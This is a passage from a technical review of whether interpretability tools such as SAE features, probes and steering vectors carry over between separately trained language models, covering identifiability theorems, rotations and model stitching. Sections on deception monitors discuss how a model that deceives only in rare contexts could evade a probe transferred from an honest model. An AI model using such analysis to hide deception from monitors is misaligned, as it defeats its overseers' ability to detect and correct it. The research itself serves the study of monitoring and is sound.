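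The match rate depends heavily on how the SAE is built and trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training and an older SAE design that penalises total activity. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an SAE with only 15 dictionary entries, repeated the training five times, and matched 93.3% of features on average. The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction quality was close to the reference much earlier, so an SAE that reconstructs well may still have features that another training run would not reproduce.

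Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, two SAEs will learn the same features up to reordering. One of the theorem's assumptions is that all the best possible SAEs for the data share a single set of features. The main dispute is whether real activations satisfy that assumption. If many different sets of features reconstruct the activations equally well, more data will not make the SAEs learn the same one.

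Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this kind of ambiguity in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared, counting any decoder cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable features did not recur individually, but together they occupied a lower-dimensional subspace that did recur across seeds. Li and colleagues had seen the same pattern in image networks a decade earlier. The SAE's axes within such a subspace seem more or less arbitrary, so claims about the subspace hold but claims about its individual components do not.

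Removing the stable features also damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones, while stable features more often concerned phrases and broader meanings. A researcher who wants to claim that two models share a deception feature could therefore start by retraining the first model's SAE. If the feature does not reappear, its absence from the second model's SAE is weak evidence that the second model lacks it.

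### SAE features in different models

To compare SAEs from different models, Lan and colleagues match each feature with the one in the other SAE whose activity correlates with it most strongly, then compare the arrangement of the paired decoder vectors using SVCCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA lists the distances between all pairs of decoder vectors in each model and correlates the two lists. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings, and RSA was 0.195, against about 0.0004. Both results are far above chance, but RSA tests the geometry claim more directly because it compares distances, while SVCCA can be high even when the main directions have been stretched by different amounts. The evidence therefore supports a shared linear structure more strongly than a shared set of distances.

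Both scores describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs most active on punctuation, spaces and other tokens they considered meaningless, pairs with no keyword in common among their top tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of pairs remained, but for Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B only 7% did, and SVCCA fell to 0.3. Removing the "non-concept" pairs raised the scores considerably.

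Small groups of related features sometimes did better. In a comparison of two Pythia models, 24 emotion features scored 0.83 on SVCCA, against 0.15 when the pairing within the group was shuffled. In two Gemma models, 21 country features scored 0.39, against 0.17 when shuffled, and did not pass the significance test. Lan and colleagues did not test refusal or deception this way, and since the results varied between groups, those concepts may not match across models as well as emotions did.

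Another approach is to build the correspondence into training. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one feature dictionary for four model families, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Held-out models could then be added by training only their encoders, decoders and biases. A shared dictionary is useful for giving features the same labels in every model, but it cannot show that separately trained SAEs would have found those features. It also doesn't constrain angles, because each model has its own decoder.

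### McCann's rotation between small models

McCann makes the much stronger claim that separately trained transformers of the same design compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates. The study covers toy transformers that track nested brackets and have about 104,000 parameters, and nine Pythia-70m models with 71 million parameters and a width of 512. The Pythia models were trained from different seeds and share no weights.

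McCann trained an SAE on the first Pythia model and applied it unchanged to the activations of the others, at seven points in the residual stream. McCann scored the reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse. Averaged over models, the scores ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and were negative at every internal point from layer 2 onward. McCann then fitted a Procrustes rotation for each pair of models, using a single batch of activations, and rotated the other models' activations into the first model's coordinates. The same SAE then scored between 0.85 and 0.99. In the toy models, rotation brought scores to about 0.97–0.99.

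This is good evidence that the original failure was largely a mismatch of coordinates. It is weaker evidence that the models share features, because in McCann's control on the toy models, the SAE scored 0.94–0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The noise contains no features, so most of the high score after rotation could come from matching the mean and covariance.

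A more demanding test compares when each SAE entry is active in the two models. McCann ran the first model's SAE on both models' activations for the same text and correlated each entry's results. In the Pythia models, the average correlation was close to zero before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of entries reached a correlation above 0.5. Rotation therefore recovers some of the match on individual tokens, but much less than you would expect from the explained variance.

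The study also does not establish whether a rotation is the right class of map. Procrustes always returns an orthogonal matrix, so the exact orthogonality that McCann notes is not evidence for a rotation. Comparing a rotation with an affine map on held-out activations would be more informative, but McCann does not report such a comparison. The correlations are imperfect, so a more flexible map might do better.

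The toy models also show that similar activations can come from different weights. McCann searched the symmetries described above for a version of one toy model whose weights matched another's. The best match had an error about 280 times the preset threshold, although the models' outputs were nearly identical. The effects of removing a component from one model correlated only moderately with the effects of removing its counterpart from the other (0.52 to 0.69). Matching activations at one layer therefore do not establish that the models share circuits.

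### A conflict between two of McCann's results

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each model and compared their decoder vectors directly, without rotating them. In the toy models, at least 98% of features at the later points in the stream had a match with cosine above 0.5. At the middle layers of the Pythia models, the figure was at least 99%, and the average best cosine was between 0.91 and 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoders are aligned across models, while the encoders read from rotated coordinates.

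The two models' SAE feature directions can't have an average cosine of 0.9 if the rotation is random and the SAEs have learned their models' features. An SAE's decoder rebuilds the activations that its encoder reads, so both work in the same coordinates. If model B's activations are a rotated copy of model A's, then B's feature directions should be rotated too. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a direction and a randomly rotated copy of it averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. An SAE eight times as wide as the stream has 4,096 entries, and even the best of 4,096 such cosines would be only about 0.16, so chance can't produce an average of 0.9.

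The match rate is also inconsistent with the results from SAEs trained on the same model, where agreement should be easier because the coordinates are identical.

| Study | SAEs compared | Matching rule | Features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Two seeds, same Pythia-160M model | Encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 96 seeds, same GPT-2 model | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | About 75% on average |
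| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million tokens against 500 million, same Gemma-2-2B model | Strict one-to-one match | 29% |
| McCann | Different Pythia-70m models | Decoder cosine above 0.5 | At least 99% at middle layers |

McCann's threshold is looser, but that does not explain an average cosine above 0.9. The most likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same weights. If the training code used one random seed throughout, every dictionary began as the same list of vectors, and a short training run would have left those vectors close to where they started. McCann does not state how the SAEs were initialised, but they were trained on only 65,536 tokens of Pythia activations, about 1/76 of the smallest sample Ghosh and colleagues used.

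Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same random seed. They concluded that another group's success in matching features between adjacent Gemma layers probably depended on the shared seed.

If shared starting weights are the explanation, the 98% figure is evidence against shared features. Suppose both dictionaries contain nearly the same list of vectors, d_1, d_2 and so on, and the random rotation R maps A's activations to B's. Applying R to A's features gives R·d_1, R·d_2 and so on. These are nearly perpendicular to the corresponding entries in B's dictionary, which are still close to d_1 and d_2. The two dictionaries would therefore match only before the models are aligned. Two simple experiments could test this, one giving each SAE a different seed and the other comparing the decoder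 vectors after applying R.

### How random is the rotation?

McCann's evidence that the rotation is uniformly random starts with its distance from the identity. For any rotation R in d dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2·trace(R)

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. A random rotation has a trace near zero, so for d = 512 the distance should be about √1024 = 32. McCann measured 31.99. But a permutation that moves every coordinate also has a trace of zero and a distance of exactly 32, so this test cannot distinguish a random rotation from a reordering of the axes.

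A second test compared the eigenvalues of the fitted rotations with those of uniformly random ones and found no detectable difference (p = 1.000). This result is less decisive than it looks because the eigenvalues of a large random rotation are spread very evenly around a circle, and so are those of a permutation that moves all 512 coordinates in a single cycle. The test also assumes independent data points, but eigenvalues tend to be spaced apart, which pushes p toward 1.

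The most useful test is a direct search for the nearest permutation, which was at a distance of 29.6. McCann attributes the small improvement over 32 to the search itself, since some permutation will always fit a random matrix slightly better than the identity does. So at this scale, there is no sign that the models share the same residual-stream axes in a different order.

In all three tests, the data do little to constrain the fitted rotation along directions where activations barely vary, so the rotation is partly arbitrary there. McCann describes the activations before the first Pythia block as extremely low-rank, so this applies to most directions at that point. A fitted rotation can then look random even if the axes that matter are related in an orderly way. If training had no preferred axes, we would expect random starting weights to produce a random rotation anyway. A claim about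 geometry depends much more on how well the rotation fits than on which rotation it is.

The axes also shift during a single training run. In one Pythia model, the rotation fitted between steps 3,000 and 143,000 at layer 3 was a distance of 16.81 from the identity. By the formula above, this corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.72 between a direction and its later counterpart. An SAE from one checkpoint scored −0.86 on the other without the rotation and 0.73 with it. McCann treats the result as tentative because it covers one layer of one model, but it suggests even two checkpoints of the same model may need a map.

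### What happened to the steering vectors

McCann took three steering vectors from one Pythia model, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them unchanged to the others. The vectors changed the other models' output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's, measured by KL divergence. The paper calls these results "inverted", but KL divergence measures the size of a change and not its direction, so the results don't show that a vector for positive sentiment made the other models more negative.

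A random rotation is also unlikely to produce a reversal. A reversed vector has a cosine of −1 with the correct one, while a randomly rotated vector has a cosine near 0. The rotated vector should instead act like an unrelated disturbance, which fits the larger changes that McCann observed.

McCann recommends rotating the steering vector before adding it, but the paper reports no measurement of whether this improves steering. Its abstract presents the transfer of steering vectors as a result, while McCann's companion post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists better steering after rotation among its predictions. The experiment therefore shows that unmapped vectors fail, but not that rotating them fixes the problem. One researcher did the whole study, on models far smaller than those in current use, and McCann names models above 10 billion parameters as the main untested case.

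### Do larger models become more alike?

If models converged on one geometry as they improved, the mismatches described so far might matter less for the most capable systems. Huh and colleagues proposed such convergence in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. For their main evidence, they gave vision models a set of images and language models the matching captions, then measured how similarly the two kinds of model arranged the items. The similarity was higher for more capable language models.

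*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeats the analysis on 204 pairs of models and 1,024 image-caption pairs. For some models the width was eight times the number of examples, a setting in which CKA is high even for unrelated activations. The paper's shuffling test supplies a threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure whose maximum is 1, the corrected score is

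s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

so a perfect match still scores 1 and anything at or below τ scores 0.

Calibration reduced the correlation between a pair's linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for the measure based on shared nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Both global measures still correlate somewhat with ability, but most of the apparent trend came from comparing wider and deeper models. Since Procrustes and CKA measure similarity up to rotation, this result removes much of the evidence that capable models are approaching the same geometry up to rotation.

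In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* attributed the apparent split between local and global agreement to the measures themselves, since the local measure depends on which items are neighbours while the global ones depend on exact similarities. It introduced a global measure that, like the local one, ignores exact distances. This measure joins each model's items into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length, and scores the share of links that the two models' trees have in common. The score was well above chance for every one of the same 204 pairs, and it rose with ability much as the neighbour score did.

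The researchers then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference reduces a link's weight to 0.39, the neighbour score kept 39.2% of its original value and the tree score 34.9%. At a setting ten times stricter, both kept less than 6%. Some decline is inevitable because the weights can only lower the scores. More informatively, the scores also rose less steeply with ability as the requirement became stricter, at both the local and the global scale.

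Agreement about which items are nearest neighbours does not establish the geometry claim. It also does not guarantee a linear map between the models, because a curved map can preserve neighbours while bending a straight boundary. A linear map does not guarantee agreement about neighbours either, since a shear can change which items are nearest while preserving every linear probe. These measures do not test component claims, because none of them is computed on individual neurons or SAE features.

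These experiments also compare vision models with language models, using everyday images and captions. Two language models trained on similar text might match more closely.

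## What identical outputs imply about internal representations

Researchers usually fit a map between two models and measure how well it works. Identifiability theory instead studies how far a model's observable behaviour determines its hidden parts. If two language models assign the same probability to every next token after every text, then, under a mild condition, an invertible linear map relates their final activations exactly. This is a strong theoretical reason for comparing language models with linear maps. But the result requires exactly equal outputs and covers only the final layer, and both restrictions matter a great deal for safety features.

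### From equal probabilities to a linear map

A language model converts its final activation into next-token probabilities with a function called the softmax:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here x is the text so far, f(x) is the final activation at its last token, and g(y) is the output vector for a candidate token y. The sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. (Papers on this topic call f(x) the "embedding", but it is at the opposite end of the model from the input embedding h_0.) Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, point out that GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT all have this form. Their proof takes only a few lines.

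Suppose models A and B have the same vocabulary, the same width d and the same output probabilities. In the ratio of two tokens' probabilities the denominators cancel, so the logarithm of the ratio for tokens y and z is f(x)·(g(y) − g(z)). Equal probabilities therefore imply

f_A(x)·(g_A(y) − g_A(z)) = f_B(x)·(g_B(y) − g_B(z))

Now keep z fixed, choose d other tokens, and write one such equation for each. If the matrix L_A has A's d difference vectors as its columns, and L_B has B's, the equations combine into

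L_Aᵀ f_A(x) = L_Bᵀ f_B(x)

When L_A has an inverse, this gives

f_A(x) = T f_B(x), where T = (L_Aᵀ)⁻¹ L_Bᵀ

T depends only on the output vectors, so the same matrix works for every text. Substituting it back gives the rule for the output vectors:

g_A(y) − g_A(z) = (T⁻¹)ᵀ (g_B(y) − g_B(z))

This is the inverse-transpose rule for probes again. (If the output layer also adds a bias to each token's score, the same proof works with an extra coordinate fixed at 1, and the map becomes affine.)

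The mild condition, called diversity, guarantees that the inverses exist. It requires that A's final activations span all d dimensions, and that the differences between A's output vectors do too. The second requirement takes a vocabulary of at least d + 1 tokens, which language models easily have. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and a width d of at most 1,600.

At the final layer, the theorem proves both the readout claim and the intervention claim. Every linear probe on A has an exact counterpart on B. Adding v to B's final activation changes the next-token probabilities exactly as adding Tv to A's does, because there are no later layers that could use the activations differently.

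Identical outputs do not imply that two models have the same internal geometry. T can be any invertible matrix, since the two transformation rules cancel in every dot product. The directions for refusal and harmfulness could therefore be 90 degrees apart in one model and 27 degrees apart in the other, as in the earlier shear example. For the same reason, individual units in the two models need not correspond.

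Roeder and colleagues also tested for the predicted relationship in practice. They trained two small word-prediction models with two-dimensional activations on the same text, and found a linear map that brought the two sets of activations close together. Across their experiments, the fit improved with more data, larger networks and longer training.

### Different widths and directions that do nothing

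In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) extend the theorem to models that have different widths or fail the diversity condition. The probabilities depend only on dot products between final activations and differences of output vectors, so any part of an activation perpendicular to all those differences has no effect on the output. They project away the parts of the activations and output vectors that have no effect, and prove that an invertible linear map relates what remains in the two models. They call the number of remaining dimensions the model's effective complexity.

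Marconato and colleagues construct two models that have identical outputs, but whose activations are not related by any linear map. The first model has width 2 and three tokens, with output vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The differences between these vectors all lie along the second axis, so the first coordinate of the activation adds the same amount to every token's score and cancels in the softmax. The second model adds a cosine term to that coordinate.

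The unused coordinate could contain anything. In model A it could encode whether a statement is a lie, while in model B it could contain only noise. Even the claim that the two models contain the same information would then be false, although their outputs would be identical.

Large vocabularies make this unlikely at the final layer of a real language model, but they also limit how far the extension applies to models of different sizes. Models with identical output distributions have equal effective complexity. If models of widths 2,304 and 3,584 both satisfied the diversity condition, their effective complexities would equal their widths, so their outputs could not be identical. For the outputs to match exactly, the wider model would have to leave at least 1,280 dimensions unused. The theorem also assumes a shared vocabulary, although Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a version holds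 for the tokens two vocabularies share.

### Properties that all equivalent models share

The title *All or None* refers to a result about linear probes. Take a text s and append the question q, "Is the text written in English?" The model's answer depends on its final activation after the question, f(s + q). In Marconato and colleagues' definition, a model linearly represents the question if, along the directions that matter for the answer, this activation is an affine function of the activation before the question:

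f(s + q) = C f(s) + c

The matrix C and shift c must be the same for every text. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" are then

f(s + q)·(g(yes) − g(no)) = w·f(s) + constant, where w = Cᵀ(g(yes) − g(no))

So w is a linear probe that predicts the model's answer before anyone asks the question. If one model has this property, every model with the same output distribution has it too, provided that the directions involved affect the outputs, which the diversity condition guarantees. The proof works because T turns an affine relation between A's activations into one between B's.

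The question could instead be "Is this statement true?", though this example is not in the paper. If A linearly represents that question, B does as well, and the matching probes give the same scores. But the scores predict the models' answers, so if both models would falsely answer "yes", both probes' scores would indicate "yes". A deception monitor needs to detect that a model represents a statement as false even when it is about to call the statement true. A researcher could train a probe for this on independently labelled statements, and if it worked on A's final activations, the equation f_A = T f_B would give an equivalent probe for B. The theorem does not establish whether the final activations contain that information.

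Marconato and colleagues also define a steering version, in which adding a vector v changes the answer to one question without changing the answers to others. For yes/no questions, such a vector exists whenever the probe for the first question is not a weighted sum of the probes for the others. This follows from the formula but does not describe what would happen in a transformer. The computation at later tokens uses the earlier layers' activations for s but never the final layer's, so adding v to f(s) would affect the prediction of the token immediately after s but not the answer to a question already appended.

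The difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". When diversity fails, the theorem guarantees that models with identical outputs share such parallels only within the subspace that affects the outputs, yet researchers regularly see them in plots of the whole space. Marconato and colleagues suggest that diversity may hold in these models, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours some of the equivalent solutions over others. In the second case, the theorem would not fully explain the similarity between models.

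### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Separately trained models almost never have exactly equal outputs. With enough capacity and perfect training, two models would both match the distribution of their training text, and therefore each other. Marconato and colleagues say this may not happen because a fixed width limits which distributions a model can represent, and because the softmax gives every string a nonzero probability, although many strings never occur in real text. To be useful in practice, the theorem would therefore need to hold approximately when the outputs are nearly equal.

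Nielsen and colleagues (2025) prove that two models with close output distributions can have very different internal representations if closeness is measured by KL divergence. For a single text, this is the average of log(p_A(y)/p_B(y)) over tokens y drawn from model A's distribution, and the paper averages this value over texts. KL divergence is a natural choice because the usual training loss equals the KL divergence from the data plus a constant.

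Nielsen and colleagues' counterexample starts with a model whose output vectors all have length ρ. Its final activations form clusters, each closest in angle to the output vector of its most likely token. To make the second model, they rearrange the output vectors and move each cluster along with its vector, so every activation keeps its length and its angle to the correct output vector. In two dimensions, an invertible linear map either keeps the order of directions around the circle or reverses it, so it cannot undo a general rearrangement of the clusters.

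As ρ grows, both models become almost certain of the same token and the KL divergence tends to zero, but the activations do not change. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA correlation between the activations never rose above 0.001.

The models differ on the unlikely tokens. Suppose model A gives three tokens probabilities of 0.998, 0.0019 and 0.0001, and model B swaps the last two. The KL divergence is about 0.005. If both models make the two unlikely tokens 100 times less likely, the divergence falls to about 0.00005. But the models' probabilities for each of those tokens still differ by a factor of 19, and the final activations have to account for that factor.

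Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers with two-dimensional final activations, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. In one training run, the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". The test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA correlation was only 0.55. The experiment shows that equal performance does not imply linearly related activations, but it is not a real-world case of the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, which is not small. Two dimensions for ten classes is also much less room than a language model has. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

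### Matching the logits

Nielsen and colleagues also propose a distance between models' outputs for which closeness does imply similar representations. It compares log-probabilities, rescaled by how much they vary, so unlikely tokens count as well. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of representational dissimilarity that runs from 0 to 1 is at most 2dε, where d is the width of the representation. This bound is loose. At a width of 4,096, it is informative only when ε is below 1/8,192. The CIFAR-10 pair had a width of 2, so ε had to be below 0.25, but the measured distance was about 1.55.

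Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. The logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) before the softmax, shifted so that they average zero over the vocabulary. The squared logit distance D² is the average over texts of the squared difference between the two models' lists of logits. For models of equal width, the paper proves that

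mean CCA correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(d·μ)

where μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of their d main directions. The paper proves a similar bound for probes. If a linear probe reads a concept from one model, some linear probe reads it from the other with an average error of at most a constant times D². The constant depends on the probe.

A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if neither model gives any token a very low probability. If τ is the lowest probability that either model ever assigns, then

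D² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) · KL

With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of one millionth would allow D² to be about 23.

This matters for distillation, in which developers train a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers on synthetic bird pictures to identify both the bird's class and an attribute such as crest colour. They trained the students only on the teachers' class predictions.

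| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Students trained on logits (two versions) | 92% | 72–75% | 0.99 |

Random guessing would get about 3% of the attributes right, so the KL student lost nearly all of a concept that its teacher represented linearly, even though its class accuracy did not drop. The comparison does not isolate the effect of KL divergence, because the logit students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the KL students did. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how well each kind of training worked. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet run the experiment on language models.

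Researchers have found strong linear similarity between models trained with the ordinary loss. One suggested explanation is the early phase of training. Affine maps often carry features between real language models, but the weak guarantees here mean that similar outputs alone cannot explain why these maps succeed.

### Middle layers

All these theorems concern the final activation, but researchers usually read and steer safety features in the middle of a model. Suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b, and has to output a. Its hidden layer could hold (a, b) or just (a, 0), as long as later weights use only the first coordinate. The outputs are identical, but a probe for b works only in the first version. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies this freedom in deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with no nonlinear steps. It shows that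 the weights can drift continuously, changing the hidden activations while the output stays the same. The drift affects what linear decoders can read, which inputs have similar hidden activations, and how sensitive the network is to noise.

Nonlinear steps can remove much of this freedom. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that if a ReLU network's weights meet certain rank conditions, almost any other network with the same architecture that computes exactly the same function has the same neurons, up to reordering and positive scaling. For those networks, identical outputs establish even the component claim, a much stronger result than the final-layer theorem gives for language models.

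But this guarantee can't be checked a few layers at a time. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs an example with three layers. The outputs of the first two layers determine those layers' weights, and the same is true of the last two, but the outputs of all three don't determine the weights of all three. The second layer's outputs are bounded, so large enough biases keep every neuron in the third layer above zero. ReLU then changes nothing, and the third layer behaves like a plain matrix. Both results apply to simple ReLU networks with exactly equal outputs, not to transformers.

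*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) shows that how tightly the outputs constrain an internal layer depends on whether the later layers are close to bi-Lipschitz, meaning they neither shrink nor stretch distances beyond fixed factors. If the later layers map two different activations to almost the same output, we can learn little from the output about how the model represented the difference between them.

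A deceptive model could easily lose information between its middle layers and its output. For example, it might represent a statement as false in a middle layer but answer that it is true. If the later layers discard the distinction between "false, but I will say true" and "true", we can infer almost nothing from identical outputs about how another model represents that distinction, or whether it represents it at all.

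### Models that differ only in rare contexts

If model A is honest and model B gives the same outputs except in rare contexts, where it deceives, the exact theorem does not apply to them because their output distributions differ. If the distributions were equal everywhere, a monitor would have no difference in behaviour to catch.

Rare differences between models barely affect average KL divergence. If B deceives in one context in a million, and the KL divergence there is 10, the average is 0.00001, a tenth of the smallest value in Nielsen and colleagues' simulation. Logit distance gives unlikely tokens more weight, but it is also an average over texts, so differences in unlikely contexts still count for little. The bound on probe error is an average too, so a transferred probe could satisfy it while failing in every context where B deceives. If some direction varies only in rare contexts,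 μ is tiny, and the CCA bound is uninformative unless the logits match extremely closely.

The derivation also shows that a map fitting all ordinary text perfectly must still fail in every context where B deceives. Suppose the models' outputs agree exactly on all ordinary texts, and those texts satisfy the diversity condition. Then f_A(x) = T f_B(x) holds for all of them. If the equation also held in a context where B deceives, the models would produce the same outputs there, but their outputs differ.

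A probe w trained on A can still work in contexts where the map T fails to match B's activations to A's. In those contexts, its score on B's mapped activation is off by w·(f_A(x) − T f_B(x)). This error is zero if the discrepancy f_A(x) − T f_B(x) is perpendicular to w, and it could be large otherwise. Testing on ordinary text can't show which is the case, because the discrepancy is zero on all of it.

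## Affine maps: carrying features from one language model to another

The identifiability theorem gives no guarantee for middle layers, so researchers must test whether affine maps carry features between models at those layers. One direct test is model stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a fitted map and measures how well the combined model performs.

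### Building and testing a stitch

Chen and colleagues stitched pairs of models from the same family, which share a tokenizer and therefore process identical tokens. They ran both models on 180,000 samples of web text, recorded the activations h_A and h_B at one layer of each, and fitted two affine maps:

W·h_A + t ≈ h_B and V·h_B + s ≈ h_A

Training minimises the squared error of each map plus the squared error of each round trip (A to B to A, and B to A to B). The round-trip terms push the two maps to undo each other.

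To test the stitch, they run A up to the chosen layer, apply the first map, and pass the result through B's remaining layers to predict the next token. The table gives the average next-token loss and its percentage increase over the loss of the model that supplies the later layers.

| Pair (A, B) | A alone | B alone | A's early layers, B's later layers | B's early layers, A's later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
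| Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |

Loss is a logarithm, so these percentages can mislead. An increase from 2.36 to 3.28 means the probability of the correct token falls by a typical factor of 2.5. Stitching Gemma-2-2B's early layers to Gemma-2-9B's later layers produces a model that predicts worse than either model alone. The corresponding GPT-2 stitch does much better, with a loss almost equal to the small model's own.

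Mapping A's activations into B's space and back raised A's loss by less than 1% in every pair. This is weak evidence that the models are similar, because the round trip never uses B's layers and the maps were trained directly to make it accurate. The opposite round trip, from Gemma-2-9B into the smaller model's 2,304 dimensions and back, is more informative. It raised Gemma-2-9B's loss by 13%, so the smaller space could not preserve all the information the larger model uses.

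Part of the loss may come from using only affine maps. *BridgeKV* (2026) compares maps between two Llama models' attention caches, which hold the keys and values for earlier tokens. A linear map scored 64.4 on text overlap, a small neural network 64.8, and a linear map with a nonlinear correction 67.0.

### Matching activations or matching performance

Chen and colleagues fit their maps to activations, mainly because this takes less compute than training through the later layers. The alternative is to train the map so that the stitched model performs well, which *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) calls task loss matching. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), an early study of image networks, reports that this method gave good performance even when one network had learned to classify objects and the other to recognise attributes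 of celebrity faces.

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined a late layer of one small image network to a much earlier layer of another, and the combined network still had high accuracy. They suspected that their maps produced activations different from those the receiving layers normally get, but that led to similar answers. A map fitted only to activations cannot learn to do this, since its training never involves the task.

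However, matching activations closely does not guarantee good performance. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M whose outputs pointed in nearly the same direction as the real activations (average cosine 0.97). When they replaced the larger model's activations with mapped ones, the share of responses containing the correct answer fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. The mapped vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length raised the share only to 0.8%. Mapped activations from the wrong questions gave a similar share, 0.6%.

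A high cosine can be misleading because activations at one layer often share a large component, and a map can score well by predicting only that component. Partial success is also hard to detect because the starting accuracy was low. Zhang and Xin's result therefore does not contradict the Pythia stitch in the table, which already increased loss enough to ruin many answers.

### Transferring a sparse autoencoder

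Because the maps are affine, they can carry a whole SAE from A to B without further training. Write A's SAE as

f = σ(E·h_A + e), reconstruction = D·f + b

where E is the encoder matrix, the columns of D are the dictionary vectors, and σ sets most of the f's to zero. To use it on B, map B's activation down to A, apply the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up:

f = σ(E·(V·h_B + s) + e) = σ((EV)·h_B + (E·s + e))

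W·(D·f + b) + t = (WD)·f + (W·b + t)

The result is another SAE, with encoder EV and dictionary WD. The encoder rows transfer the way probes do, and the dictionary vectors transfer the way steering vectors do.

The transferred SAEs reconstructed activations much less well than the originals. Chen and colleagues report that the original Gemma SAE left 21% of the variance unexplained on the 2B model, and its transferred version left 42% on the 9B model. The corresponding figures were 17% and 52% for Pythia, and 11% and 39% for GPT-2. One reason is that the transferred dictionary cannot represent every dimension of the larger model's activations.

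The formula makes each entry in the transferred SAE from exactly one entry in the original, so the one-to-one match between them isn't evidence for the component claim. The angles between dictionary vectors can also change, since W need not be a rotation.

Transferred SAEs are still useful as starting points. On Pythia-160m, training that started from a transferred SAE took about 30–50% less computation than training from random weights to explain around 90% of the variance. The dictionary vectors also moved less during training, which suggests the map had put them near useful positions. An SAE trained from random weights could still settle on different features.

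### Probes and steering vectors for languages

Probes transferred better than SAEs. Chen and colleagues applied a probe trained on Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m's mapped activations. Averaged over eight classification tasks, it was about as accurate as a probe trained on Pythia-160m itself. Probes that used only a few SAE features transferred poorly on tasks about code and language, but nearly matched native performance once their weights were refitted. The transferred features therefore contained the information, but the original weights no longer extracted it correctly.

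For steering, they computed the average difference between activations on a foreign language and on English, then used it to make a Gemma model answer English prompts in that language. Over 20 languages, Gemma-2-9B's own vectors succeeded 32% of the time on average, and vectors transferred from Gemma-2-2B succeeded 22% of the time. Results varied widely between languages.

| Language | Gemma-2-9B's own vector | Vector from Gemma-2-2B |
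|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

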